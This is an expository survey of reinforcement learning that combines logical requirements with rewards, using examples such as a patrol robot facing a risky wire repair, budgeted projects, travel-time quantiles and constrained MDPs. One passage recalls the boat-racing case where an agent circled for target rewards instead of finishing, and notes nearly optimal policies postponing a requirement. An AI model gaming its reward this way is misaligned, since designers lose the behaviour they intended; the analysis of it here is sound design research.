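Falah and colleagues recommend the satisfaction reading for a mission with a single rover, which should take the safe loop, and the expectation reading for a fleet of drones. With 100 drones, the safe loop keeps about 50 in the green zone at any time and loses none. The risky route loses about ten at the start but keeps the other 90 in the green zone permanently.

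The expectation reading assigns each run a number, the share of time, while the satisfaction reading assigns it a yes or no. Neither result determines the other. A robot that briefly visits a server room after 1, 2, 4, 8, … hours satisfies the property with certainty, but it makes only 17 visits in the first ten years, and its share of time in the room tends to 0. A designer who wants regular visits would have to specify this explicitly, for example by limiting the time between visits.

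The two readings need different rewards. For satisfaction, Falah and colleagues adapt the ζ construction by giving the agent a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ζ when it leaves an accepting state. For expectation, the agent receives a reward of 1 per unit of time spent in accepting states. In tests with ζ = 0.99, the learning algorithm found the correct values for the Mars example, 1 for satisfaction and 0.9 for expectation.

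In the other ten benchmarks, the best values were the same under both readings. The task was to reach a state that the system never leaves, and the time before arrival does not affect a long-run average. Therefore, only the Mars example tests whether the two rewards lead to different behaviour.

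## An office robot that must keep patrolling and also earn reward

A robot often has to meet a logical requirement and also do well by some other measure, such as speed. Hahn and colleagues study this combination in the 2023 paper with the footnote on terminology. In their main example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D, in that order, and gets a reward of 1 for each completed lap. An electrical wire hanging from the ceiling blocks the way between A and B. The robot can go from A to B through D and C and then retrace its steps, or it can try to fix the wire. Attempting the repair permanently disables the robot with probability 1/5. Otherwise, the robot can use the short loop from then on.

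Suppose for illustration that a lap takes 24 steps by the safe route and 12 after a repair, that the robot makes any repair attempt at the very start, and that the discount factor is 0.99. The safe route then earns

γ²⁴ + γ⁴⁸ + γ⁷² + … = γ²⁴/(1 − γ²⁴) ≈ 3.7,

and the repair earns 0.8 × γ¹²/(1 − γ¹²) ≈ 6.2. An agent that maximises discounted reward will therefore try the repair, although this lowers the probability of patrolling forever from 1 to 0.8.

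A discount factor close enough to 1 solved this kind of problem when the task was to reach a goal, but it doesn't here. The repair is worth 0.8(1 + γ⁻¹²) times as much as the safe route, a ratio above 1.6 for every discount factor. The repair also has the higher average reward, at 0.8/12 ≈ 0.067 per step compared with 1/24 ≈ 0.042. Both objectives measure reward from laps, so completing twice as many in four runs out of five outweighs completing none in the fifth.

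The repair increases average reward only if the repaired lap takes fewer than 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 steps. For discounted reward with γ = 0.99, the lap must take fewer than about 19.6 steps.

| Route | Discounted reward | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, 24 steps | 3.67 | 0.042 |
| Repair, then 12 steps | 6.24 | 0.067 |
| Repair, then 16 steps | 4.59 | 0.050 |
| Repair, then 20 steps | 3.59 | 0.040 |

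(On a square floor, the safe route covers six sides and the short loop four, so 16 steps would be more realistic than 12.)

Hahn and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between maximising expected reward and maximising the probability that the reward is positive. That difference is real, but it doesn't quite explain the failure here, because a robot that completes one safe lap and then tries the repair earns a positive reward in every run and still patrols forever with a probability of only 0.8.

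### Probability first, reward second

Hahn and colleagues propose the *omega-regular reward machine*, a reward machine in which some transitions are also accepting. The machine for the patrol has five memory states. It tracks visits to A, B, C, and D in that order, then gives a reward of 1 as it returns to its initial state. The designer only has to mark that last transition as accepting.

The objective is *lexicographic*. The agent first maximises the satisfaction probability, here the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often. It uses the discounted reward only to choose among policies that tie for the highest probability. The agent therefore prefers the safe route, with a satisfaction probability of 1, to the repair, with 0.8.

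The reward is still needed, because a robot that takes a year to finish each lap also patrols forever with probability 1. In a second example, the robot has to bring mail and coffee to an office and may collect them in either order, but the coffee stays hotter if it gets the mail first. The accepting transitions ensure the delivery, and the rewards encode the preference for getting the mail first.

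If the designer knows the MDP, Hahn and colleagues' method takes four steps:

1. Compute the highest achievable satisfaction probability from every state, and the highest one still achievable after each action.
2. Delete every action that lowers this probability. In the example, this removes the repair.
3. Find the policy with the highest discounted reward among the remaining actions.
4. Follow that policy until the remaining discounted reward is negligible, then switch to a policy that satisfies the requirement with the highest probability.

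The last step looks like an afterthought, but it is necessary, because the policy from step 3 may never satisfy the requirement at all.

### A best policy may not exist

Hahn and colleagues show this with an agent that writes one letter per step, either a or b. It earns 1 for each a and 0 for each b, and it must write b infinitely often. With γ = 0.99, an agent that writes only a's earns the maximum discounted reward, 1/(1 − γ) = 100, but violates the requirement.

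Every policy that satisfies the requirement earns less than 100, because it must write a b at some step t with positive probability, which lowers its expected reward by γᵗ times that probability. But the loss can be arbitrarily small. An agent that writes n a's and then only b's satisfies the requirement with certainty and earns 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is about 99.3 for n = 500 and about 99.996 for n = 1,000. Each additional a increases the reward, so no policy is optimal. The method above deletes no actions here, since writing one more a never prevents the agent from writing b's later.

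The nearly optimal policies all put off meeting the requirement until the reward no longer matters. This limits an application that Hahn and colleagues suggest. In a well-known boat-racing game, the agent earned rewards for hitting targets, and the designers had assumed that it would also finish the race. Hahn and colleagues propose adding the requirement that the boat eventually finish. But if circling to hit targets earns more reward than finishing, a nearly optimal boat will circle for a thousand steps or so and then finish. A designer who wants the boat to race would need to add a deadline or a reward for finishing.

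The patrol doesn't have this problem because the robot gets its reward on the accepting transition, so delaying the patrol would also delay the reward.

### Learning in two phases

An agent that doesn't know the MDP can't delete actions in advance. Hahn and colleagues therefore translate the lexicographic objective into a single sum of rewards, which a standard algorithm such as Q-learning can maximise. Training runs have two phases, and the agent knows which one it is in:

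1. In phase one, the agent collects the machine's ordinary rewards without discounting. After each step, it stays in phase one with probability γ and moves to phase two otherwise.
2. In phase two, the ordinary rewards stop and the ζ construction takes over, with a payment of f instead of 1 when the run ends.

(The paper's formal definition swaps the probabilities of staying and leaving by mistake, but its diagram has them the right way round.)

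Leaving phase one works like the chance of breaking down at each step, so the agent's expected total there is the discounted reward. In phase two, it expects about f times the satisfaction probability, if ζ is high enough. The whole run is therefore worth about

discounted reward + f × satisfaction probability.

For the wire, the safe route scores 3.67 + f and the repair scores 6.24 + 0.8f. The safe route wins if f is above 12.9. With f = 10, the default in the paper's experiments, this robot would still try the repair, by 14.2 to 13.7. (If the repaired lap took 16 steps, any f above 4.6 would do.)

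The paper proves that a large enough f always exists. Its formula for f is essentially the largest possible difference in discounted reward, divided by the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. If the designer knows only that rewards are at most 1 per step, the difference could be as much as 100. With a gap of 0.2, the formula gives f ≈ 506, which works but is far larger than necessary.

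The gap depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so a suitable value of f does too, as with the discount factor and ζ. If the repair disabled the robot only once in a thousand attempts, f would have to be above about 4,100. Choosing a very large f to be safe makes learning harder, because a 1% error in the estimated value of a 4,100 reward is larger than everything the robot earns from its laps.

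Once trained, the robot switches phases after a fixed number of steps rather than at random. It follows its phase-one behaviour long enough that later rewards hardly count, then changes to its phase-two behaviour.

### Nine case studies

Hahn and colleagues tested the translation on nine tasks. The number of states includes the machine's memory.

| Task | What the rewards express | States | Training episodes | Seconds |
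|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheapest | take the cheapest path, not the shortest | 6 | 3,000 | 0.56 |
| twoWECs | prefer one way of satisfying the requirement | 6 | 30,000 | 4.80 |
| promises | advances for promising to meet an obligation | 16 | 3,000 | 0.71 |
| robot 4x4 | a second logical requirement | 64 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| busyRing2 | time spent negotiating access to a shared resource | 169 | 175,000 | 45.38 |
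| virus | a second logical requirement | 859 | 150,000 | 61.28 |
| officeZapPatrol | laps, with the hanging wire | 876 | 350,000 | 165.05 |
| officePreferences | mail before coffee | 1,248 | 200,000 | 77.27 |
| officeZapPreferences | mail before coffee, with the wire | 1,254 | 250,000 | 111.01 |

After each training run, Hahn and colleagues computed the correct values from the known model and checked that the learned policy matched them. So the method can find the right policies, including the safe route in the wire example, which took longest to learn.

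The tests are less useful as a guide to choosing the parameters. Six tasks worked with f = 10, but two of the office tasks used 100, and twoWECs used 500 although it has only six states. The same two office tasks set ζ to 0, which the theorems don't cover, so a single accepting transition in phase two earned the whole reward. All three office tasks also started with optimistic value estimates, without which the agent might not have explored far enough. The tests don't include a comparison with other methods, and the models are small enough for the agent to store a separate value for every state and action.

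### Average reward as the second criterion

Kazemi and colleagues use the same strict order but replace discounted reward with average reward, which changes the answer in the conflict between the two letters. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays in a workshop and 0 otherwise, but must visit its dock infinitely often. If it stays for k steps between visits and the round trip takes two steps, its average reward is k/(k + 2), which is 0.99 when k = 198. If it makes each stay longer than the last, the visits become so rare that its average reward is 1, though it still visits the dock infinitely often. So a best policy exists, but it needs unlimited memory to keep track of the growing stays.

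Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, had found the same behaviour in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications. One of their examples is an arbiter, a component that grants clients access to a shared resource. It must eventually grant every request, and it should issue as few grants as possible. An arbiter that issues a grant every k ticks scores 1 − 1/k, so a larger k is always better. Only an arbiter with infinite memory scores 1, but a finite program can come as close to 1 as desired.

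Bloem and colleagues judge a program by its worst case over all possible inputs, so a program either satisfies the specification or doesn't, with no probabilities in between. Weights are also easier to choose without chance. To give one average reward strict priority over another, they multiply the first by a constant and add the second. If all rewards are whole numbers, the constant can be the square of the number of states, times the largest value of the second reward, plus 1. For ten states and second rewards of up to 5, that is 501. Hahn and colleagues' f has no such formula, because two probabilities can be arbitrarily close.

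Kazemi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by restricting the setting. The robot must be able to get from any state to any other, and the requirement must be an *absolute liveness* property, meaning that a run that satisfies it still does so after any finite sequence of behaviour is added at the start. "Eventually reach the flag", "visit the dock infinitely often" and "eventually stay on the dock forever" all qualify. "Never enter the water" doesn't, because the robot could enter the water during the added behaviour. Any requirement that some run can satisfy will qualify if a designer puts "eventually" in front of it, but "eventually stay dry forever" lets the robot enter the water any finite number of times first.

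As with patrolling, the best satisfaction probability is then always 0 or 1. This excludes the wire example, since a disabled robot can't go anywhere. The example would qualify if a technician always came to fix the robot, but a failed repair would then only delay the patrol. Both routes would satisfy the requirement with probability 1, and the choice between them would depend on the reward.

The method adds one bit of memory to the reward machine:

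1. While the bit is 0, the agent collects the ordinary rewards. At each step, the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β.
2. While the bit is 1, every step earns less than the worst step in the normal mode. The agent can end this by taking an accepting transition, which sets the bit back to 0.
3. The agent can also reset the automaton or the bit, but it pays a large penalty each time.

In Hahn and colleagues' translation, the agent enters phase two once and stays there. Here it alternates between the two modes and must show from time to time that it can still make progress on the requirement. For any tolerance, a small enough β and a large enough penalty ensure that the learned policy satisfies the requirement with the highest probability and earns nearly the best average reward.

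Kazemi and colleagues also describe how to turn this into an exactly optimal policy, by letting β fall towards 0 after training. Their theorem requires only that β tend to 0, which isn't enough. If β is 1/2ⁱ at step i, these probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the bit changes only finitely often, and the robot in the workshop would eventually stop visiting the dock. β needs to decrease more slowly, for example as 1/(i + 1), so that the sum is infinite.

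The experiments support the method mainly for training without resets. On ten tasks with only a logical requirement, Kazemi and colleagues tried 200 random parameter settings per method and trained for 10 million steps with each. On many of the tasks, two earlier methods, including the ζ construction, failed with every setting, while the new method succeeded with at least some settings on every task. Its advantage largely disappeared when the earlier methods could reset the robot and had hand-tuned parameters. The new method, still without resets, was then the fastest on three of the ten tasks and much slower on some others. On the largest grid it took 16.4 seconds, while the earlier methods took 3.5 and 3.1 seconds.

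The journal version describes seven further tasks that tested the lexicographic objective. They had between 2 and 28 states, or up to 896 with the machine's memory included. After one or two seconds of training, the learned policies satisfied the requirement with probability 1 in all seven. The first task appears to be the conflict between workshop and dock, and the average reward there was 0.999 out of a possible 1. With β fixed at its default of 0.05, the robot could earn only about 0.91 in that task, so the evaluation presumably used a smaller or falling β. In the other six tasks, the best possible value was 0. Five results were within 0.004 of it, and the sixth was −0.1.

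For a logical requirement alone, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* needs neither restriction, but it has no place for a second criterion.

### What a strict order gives up

In the wire example, refusing a 20% risk of ending the patrol seems sensible. But a robot that strictly ranks patrolling above reward would also refuse a one-in-a-billion risk, even if the repair made every later lap a thousand times faster.

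Suppose an agent prefers a successful repair to the safe route, and the safe route to a disabled robot. The *continuity* axiom of expected utility theory then requires some probability of success at which trying the repair is as good as taking the safe route. For an agent that maximises discounted reward, this probability is 3.67/7.80, or about 0.47. Under a strict order there is no such probability, because trying the repair is worse than the safe route at every probability below 1 and better at exactly 1.

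Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, build on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. It shows that preferences that satisfy the standard axioms except continuity amount to maximising a list of numbers in strict order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues add a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. They prove that two numbers are then enough to represent the preferences: the probability of staying safe, and a utility that matters only when those probabilities are equal.

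They also prove that if both criteria are discounted rewards, there is always an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. The two-letter example doesn't contradict this, because "infinitely many b's" is not a discounted reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues regard a strict order as appropriate only where the objectives really can't be traded off, and they concede that such cases may be uncommon. They compare it with two alternatives, a penalty for risk and a limit on risk. The wire shows how the three differ:

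| Rule | Robot's choice | Probability of patrolling forever | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | safe route | 1 | 3.7 |
| Penalty, with f = 10 | repair | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Penalty, with f = 20 | safe route | 1 | 3.7 |
| Limit: probability at least 0.95 | repair with probability 1/4, otherwise safe route | 0.95 | 4.3 |

The penalty rule is the translation with a finite f, so the designer must decide how many laps satisfaction is worth. With f = 10, one percentage point of satisfaction probability is worth 0.1 laps. *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) lists such weighted preferences as one of the two dominant approaches to combining several objectives. Under the strict order, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight because satisfaction has infinite weight relative to laps.

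"Qualitative" is an odd name for the first criterion, because the agent prefers whichever policy is more likely to satisfy it, however small the difference. It would choose a policy that patrols forever with probability 0.9001 and earns almost nothing over one that does so with probability 0.9 and earns a hundred times as much. If the criterion were a yes/no requirement, a policy would either satisfy it or not, and the reward would decide the rest.

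This also makes the order fragile when the agent has to estimate the probabilities. Policies that succeed with certainty tie exactly, because certainty depends only on which transitions are possible. When the probabilities are below 1, their estimates almost never tie, so random errors can determine the ranking before the reward is considered. One remedy, which Shakerinava and colleagues mention from earlier work, is to allow some slack in the first criterion and use the reward to choose among all policies whose satisfaction probability is within, say, 0.01 of the best. This brings back a threshold requirement, with a level that depends on the best achievable probability.

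A strict order can also give patrolling no weight at all. Suppose both routes also pass the staircase from the patrolling example, where the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of falling on every lap. Every policy then has probability 0 of patrolling forever, so only the reward distinguishes them, and the robot tries the repair. Slack wouldn't help, but requiring a finite number of laps would. The robot completes 10,000 laps with probability 0.99 by the safe route and 0.79 if it tries the repair first, so a strict order on that requirement would choose the safe route again.

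## Travel time and download speed, judged by the average or by the chance of meeting a limit

If all travel times are fixed, any shortest-path algorithm can determine whether a traveller can get from Copenhagen to Kyoto in less than 15 hours. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies the case where travel times are uncertain. If every route carries a risk of delay, the traveller may have to settle for a plan that takes at most 15 hours with probability 0.9. Similarly, a research team with a fixed amount of money, unsure how each purchase or hire will turn out, might want to finish its project within budget with probability at least 0.85.

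The team's requirement contains two thresholds. The budget sets a yes-or-no test for the cost of a single run, and the 0.85 sets one for the policy's probability of staying within budget. If the team drops the 0.85, it is left with the optimisation problem of finding the policy most likely to stay within the budget. If it drops the budget instead, it can look for the smallest budget that some policy keeps to with probability at least 0.85. This smallest budget is a *quantile* of the cost.

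### Two routes to Kyoto

Suppose route A takes 12 hours with probability 0.8 and 20 hours with probability 0.2, while route B always takes 14.5 hours. Route A takes 13.6 hours on average, so a traveller who minimises expected time takes A. A time limit can change this:

| Time limit | Probability of arriving in time by A | By B |
|---|---|---|
| 13 hours | 0.8 | 0 |
| 15 hours | 0.8 | 1 |
| 20 hours | 1 | 1 |

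With a limit of 15 hours, B is the better route although it is slower on average. With a limit of 13 hours, A is better. With a limit of 20 hours, the routes tie, even though one is usually faster.

The quantiles also depend on the required probability. For a probability of 0.8, the smallest sufficient time budget is 12 hours, using route A. For any higher probability, it is 14.5 hours, using route B.

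A quantile is a number, but it isn't the expected value of any payoff. If a traveller tosses a fair coin to choose between two policies, any expected payoff is halfway between the expected payoffs of the two. To arrive on time with probability 0.9, a traveller needs a budget of 20 hours under A and 14.5 under B, and the halfway point is 17.25. But a traveller who tosses the coin needs only 14.5 hours, because the probability of arriving within that time is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The quantile therefore doesn't fit the definition of an objective as an average over runs, although satisfaction probability and discounted reward both do.

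In finance, the quantile of a cost is called the *value at risk*. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) treats an upper limit on it as a *chance constraint*, a limit on the probability of high costs. The paper notes that the value at risk doesn't reflect how large the costs above it are. At level 0.8, route A's value at risk is 12 hours whether a delayed trip takes 20 hours or 200. The *conditional value at risk* averages the worst cases, so it would be 20 or 200 hours respectively.

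### A probability bound inside a formula

An LTL formula is true or false of a run, so a designer has to add the probability bound separately. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) makes the bound part of the formula. For example, if each step takes an hour,

P≥0.85 [ F≤15 kyoto ]

is true in a state if the probability of reaching Kyoto from there within 15 steps is at least 0.85. Both thresholds are now inside a formula that is simply true or false. In an MDP the probability also depends on the policy. Verification tools usually require the bound to hold for every policy, while a designer who controls the agent needs only one policy that meets it. Basic PCTL counts steps, and extensions of it count accumulated time or cost.

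Because a probability bound is either met or not, one bound can go inside another. The formula P≥0.9 [ F P≥0.99 [ G≤100 ¬water ] ] requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches a state from which it has at least a 0.99 probability of avoiding water for the next 100 steps.

Nested bounds discard information. Suppose one plan has the same small risk at every step of the robot falling into the water for good, so that a dry robot always has a 0.98 chance of staying dry for the next 100 steps. Under another plan, the first move takes the robot with probability 0.9 to a place where this chance is always 0.99, and otherwise into the water for good. The first plan keeps the robot dry for the first 100 steps with probability 0.98, and the second with probability about 0.89. Yet only the second satisfies the formula, because 0.98 is below the inner bound and so counts as a failure.

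### Why the policy must track the remaining budget

The best policy for staying within a budget does not always choose the option that is cheaper on average. Haase and Kiefer give a small example, which we can read as a two-stage project. The first stage costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. For the second, the team can pay a contractor 3 or do the work itself, which costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. The budget is 5.

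The contractor costs 3 on average, and the team's own work costs 3.5. If the first stage cost 1, the team should hire the contractor and finish at 4. If the first stage cost 3, the contractor would bring the total to 6, so the team should do the work itself and hope for a total of 4. This policy stays within budget with probability 3/4.

A team that doesn't know what it has spent can do no better than 1/2:

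| Choice for the second stage | Total if the first stage cost 1 | Total if it cost 3 | Probability of at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the contractor | 4 | 6 | 1/2 |
| Always do the work itself | 2 or 7 | 4 or 9 | 1/2 |
| Contractor only if the first stage cost 1 | 4 | 4 or 9 | 3/4 |

Tossing a coin for the second stage doesn't help either, because both fixed choices succeed half the time.

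The designer adds the remaining budget to the state so that the policy has the information it needs. The team starts in the state (stage one, 5 left). If the first stage uses 3, it moves to (stage two, 2 left). The goal is to finish the project with at least 0 left. The problem is now "eventually reach the goal" in a larger MDP, and any method for reachability solves it. The best policy needs no other memory and no randomness.

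If costs are whole numbers, the counter needs only finitely many values, because the exact total doesn't matter once it exceeds the budget. A finite automaton can therefore do the counting, so "finish at a total cost of at most 5" is an omega-regular property, unlike a required minimum long-run average.

The same construction gives quantiles. A search tries a budget, computes the best probability, and then tries a larger or smaller budget. Haase and Kiefer provide a starting point for the search, a budget that suffices under every policy:

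B = k × ⌈n × (−ln(1 − τ)/pⁿ + 1)⌉

Here k is the largest cost of a single step, n the number of states, p the smallest non-zero transition probability and τ the required probability. For the project, k = 6, n = 3, p = 1/2 and τ = 3/4, so the formula gives an upper bound of 222. The smallest sufficient budget is 4, far below this bound, but the search needs only about eight attempts because each one halves the range.

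### Budgets with many digits

The larger MDP has a copy of each original state for every possible remaining budget. A budget of 5 requires only a few copies of each state, but a budget of €50,000 counted in cents requires about five million. Each extra digit in the budget multiplies the number of copies by ten, so the size of the MDP grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

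Haase and Kiefer determined how far a better algorithm could avoid this growth. They studied whether the probability of meeting limits on the total cost, including combinations such as "at least 10 and at most 20", can reach a given level.

| What the team controls | Can the process return to an earlier state? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the plan is fixed | no | PP-complete |
| Nothing, because the plan is fixed | yes | in PSPACE |
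| The choice of actions | no | PSPACE-complete |
| The choice of actions | yes | EXP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time. PP contains the problems for which a fast randomised program answers "yes" with probability at least one half exactly when "yes" is correct. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXP-complete problem, but minimising the expected total cost takes only polynomial time, even if costs have many digits.

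The PSPACE result holds even with a single upper limit. The proof uses a game in which the player and chance take turns deciding whether to take the next number on a list, starting with the player. The player wants the chosen numbers to add up to an exact total. A budget alone gives no reason to aim for an exact total, because spending less never violates it. Haase and Kiefer therefore let every expense end the project successfully with a small probability proportional to its size, and make the project go over budget if it reaches the end of the list. The best policy then spends as much as it can without exceeding the budget, which means hitting the total exactly.

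For processes that can return to earlier states, Haase and Kiefer left open whether the problem with a single upper limit is also EXP-hard. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues later proved a closely related result in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018). They showed that if every step costs 1 and the budget is a number of steps H, written in digits, it is EXP-hard to determine whether a given first action is optimal for reaching a goal within H steps. This isn't quite the same problem, because it compares two actions rather than a probability with a fixed level. The result still means that a planner can't always find the best first move in polynomial time.

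The problem is easier when the limit must be met with certainty, as it was for patrolling. Haase and Kiefer cite an earlier result that the smallest budget that suffices with probability 1 under every policy can be computed in polynomial time. This advantage disappears when there are two totals to track, since Haase and Kiefer prove that it is EXP-complete to decide whether some policy can, with probability 1, gain at least a given benefit at no more than a given cost.

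### Learning with the remaining budget in the state

Several recent learning methods also add the remaining budget to the state. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) applies this to a driver who has to cross a road network before a deadline. Its main example is a 5×5 grid of junctions, with an average travel time between 1 and 5 on each link. The agent observes its junction and the time left, and gets a reward of 1 if it arrives in time. An ordinary Q-learning algorithm, trained for 20 million episodes, learns a route for every deadline at once.

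At the central junction, the learned policy goes down if it has fewer than about 17 time units left and right if it has more. Farhi describes the first route as shorter but riskier, which resembles the team that does the work itself when it is short of money. From the opposite corner, the best probability of arriving in time rises from 0.36 with a budget of 80 to 0.84 with a budget of 90. (These budgets must be in a different unit, since the maximum in this experiment was 30.)

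The learned values aren't exact probabilities, because the algorithm multiplies them by a discount factor of 0.99 at every link. A route of eight links that always arrives in time gets a value of about 0.92. A detour of four more links must raise the probability of arriving by about 4% for the agent to prefer it. The discounting is unnecessary, since every episode ends when the time runs out.

For larger grids, Farhi replaces the table of values with a neural network. Training took 44 minutes for a 10×10 grid and 16.5 hours for a 60×60 grid.

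In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) track the accumulated reward, which they call the *stock*. The probability of exceeding a threshold is the expected value of a step function of the final total. In tasks with a fixed maximum length and no discounting, their method can maximise the expected value of any function of the total, including this one. They also trained an agent to play the Atari game Pong and could make it finish with different scores just by changing the starting stock.

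In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to complete tasks within a budget of steps, tool calls or generated text. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which the model writes code to operate simulated apps. At every turn, the model's input text included its total and remaining budget.

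Telling an untrained model its budget had little effect. With 36 steps allowed, the larger of the two models completed 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. Training with the better budget-based rewards did better than both this and training that rewarded success whether or not the agent stayed within budget. The trained agents also adapted to the budget, making about 1.9 tool calls per step when allowed 10 steps and about 1.5 or 1.6 when allowed 32.

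Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards, including these four. The last column shows how far each reward fell short of the best method at each budget, in percentage points of tasks completed within budget, averaged over eight experiments.

| Reward | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Over budget | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | 0 | loses up to 1 point, depending on how often and how far the agent overspends | 2.92 |
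| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Trunc | 1 | 0 | the run stops at the limit | 7.56 |

Gate pays 1 if the agent succeeds within budget and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that the experimenters measured. Trunc defines the same objective, since every policy has the same expected value under both rewards, but agents trained with it did worse. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Under Gate, a run that goes over budget continues, and the agent learns from the low reward that the extra steps were a mistake. Trunc ends the run before those steps happen, so the agent can't learn from them.

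Gate-Neg changes the objective itself. Suppose an agent close to its limit can either stop, which counts as a failure within budget, or continue, which succeeds within budget with probability p and otherwise overspends. Under Gate, continuing has an expected value of p, so it is never worse than stopping. Under Gate-Neg, its expected value is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the agent should stop whenever p is below one half. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally kept to their budgets most reliably but completed fewer tasks within them. All methods used a single random seed in each setting, so the small difference between Dual and Gate may be due to chance.

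### Limiting the average cost or every run

In a *constrained MDP*, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping its expected cost within a limit. Suppose a ticket costs €900 for route A and €500 for route B, and an employer wants to spend as little as possible with an average travel time of at most 14 hours. Route B alone is too slow, averaging 14.5 hours. If employees take A with probability q, the average falls to 14.5 − 0.9q hours, so q must be at least 5/9. The cheapest policy therefore picks a route at random, choosing A with probability 5/9, and costs about €722 per trip on average.

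One trip in nine then takes 20 hours. If the employer instead required every trip to take at most 15 hours, everyone would take route B for €500. In this case, the limit on the average costs more and leads to more very long trips. (A limit of 14 hours on every trip would rule out both routes.)

Random choices are typical of constrained MDPs. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) proves that if at least one policy meets such a constraint, some mixture of two deterministic policies maximises the agent's probability of reaching a goal under it.

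A limit on average travel time only weakly restricts how long individual trips take. If travel times can't be negative and the average is at most 15 hours, the probability of a trip of 30 hours or more could still be as high as one half. To guarantee through the average alone that at most 15% of trips take 15 hours or more, the employer would have to limit the average to 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 hours, which no route to Kyoto can meet.

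Researchers nevertheless often use expected costs because they are easy to compute. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, explain that the expected cost is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The expected reward is too, so linear programming can find the best policy.

The probability of exceeding a limit also depends on which costs occur together in the same run. Suppose a project has two stages, each with an option that costs nothing and one that costs 10. One policy tosses a coin to choose the expensive option in both stages or in neither, and another tosses a coin to decide which one stage gets it. Both policies use each option half the time and cost 10 on average. But the first costs 20 in half its runs, exceeding a budget of 10, while the second always costs exactly 10. Tracking the remaining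 budget reveals this difference, and Lu and Yi use this to learn policies with limits on discounted cost.

If a single constraint covers tasks with different budgets, an agent can also exceed some budgets and make up for it by staying under others. Lamb and colleagues warn about this and treat each budget separately. Suppose half of all users allow an agent 10 steps and the other half allow 40. An agent that always takes 20 steps stays below the average allowance of 25, but it exceeds the budget of every user who allowed 10.

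McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider the strictest version, in which the accumulated cost must stay within the budget at every moment with probability 1. Their example is a car, which can't run on expected or future fuel. If the car can refuel during the journey, even a limit on the total fuel used isn't enough, because the tank might run dry before the next petrol station.

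Here too, the policy has to know how much the agent has used. A driver without a fuel gauge must plan for the highest possible consumption on every stretch, and may have to give up a journey that would usually be possible. McMahan and Zhu convert the problem into an ordinary MDP as follows:

1. Start with the initial state and a cost of 0.
2. For each pair of state and accumulated cost, allow only the actions that stay within budget even in their most expensive outcome.
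3. Add all pairs that can result from these actions, and repeat until the task ends.
4. Use any standard planning or learning algorithm to find the best policy on these pairs.

Some pairs may turn out to be dead ends, with no allowed action later on, and the algorithm must avoid those too.

The best policy doesn't need randomness when the budget must never be exceeded. If a policy that chooses at random between several actions never exceeds the budget, each of those actions must be safe, so the agent can always take the best one. If the limit is on expected cost instead, the employer could flip a coin to choose between the slow route and the expensive one, keeping the average cost within the limit.

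The problem is still NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case. At each step, the agent decides whether to pack an item. The item's value is the reward, its weight is the cost, and the knapsack's capacity is the budget. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard. The conversion is efficient if costs have few digits, since many runs then lead to the same accumulated cost. If the designer tolerates a small overspend, the algorithm can round the costs and often find, in polynomial time, a policy that earns at least as much as the best one within the exact budget.

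### Average speed and the chance of a fast connection

A file server may run for years, so there is no final total to compare with a budget. In *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives*, Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011) describe a server on which each user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB/s and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB/s. The expected speed is

0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 20 = 416 kB/s,

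although no user ever downloads at that speed.

The *expectation objective* is to maximise this average, which suits an administrator who cares about the total data transferred. The *satisfaction objective* is to maximise the probability that the long-run average of a single run reaches a given level. A user who needs at least 1,500 kB/s has a 0.2 probability of getting it.

Suppose the administrator could instead give everyone 400 kB/s. This would slightly lower the expected speed. The chance of getting enough speed would fall from 0.2 to 0 for users who need 1,500 kB/s, but rise from 0.2 to 1 for users who need 300 kB/s. As with the two routes, either option can be better under the satisfaction objective, depending on the level.

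Falah and colleagues use the same two terms for their rover and drones, but their version of satisfaction only requires the vehicle to visit the green zones infinitely often, with no minimum share of time there.

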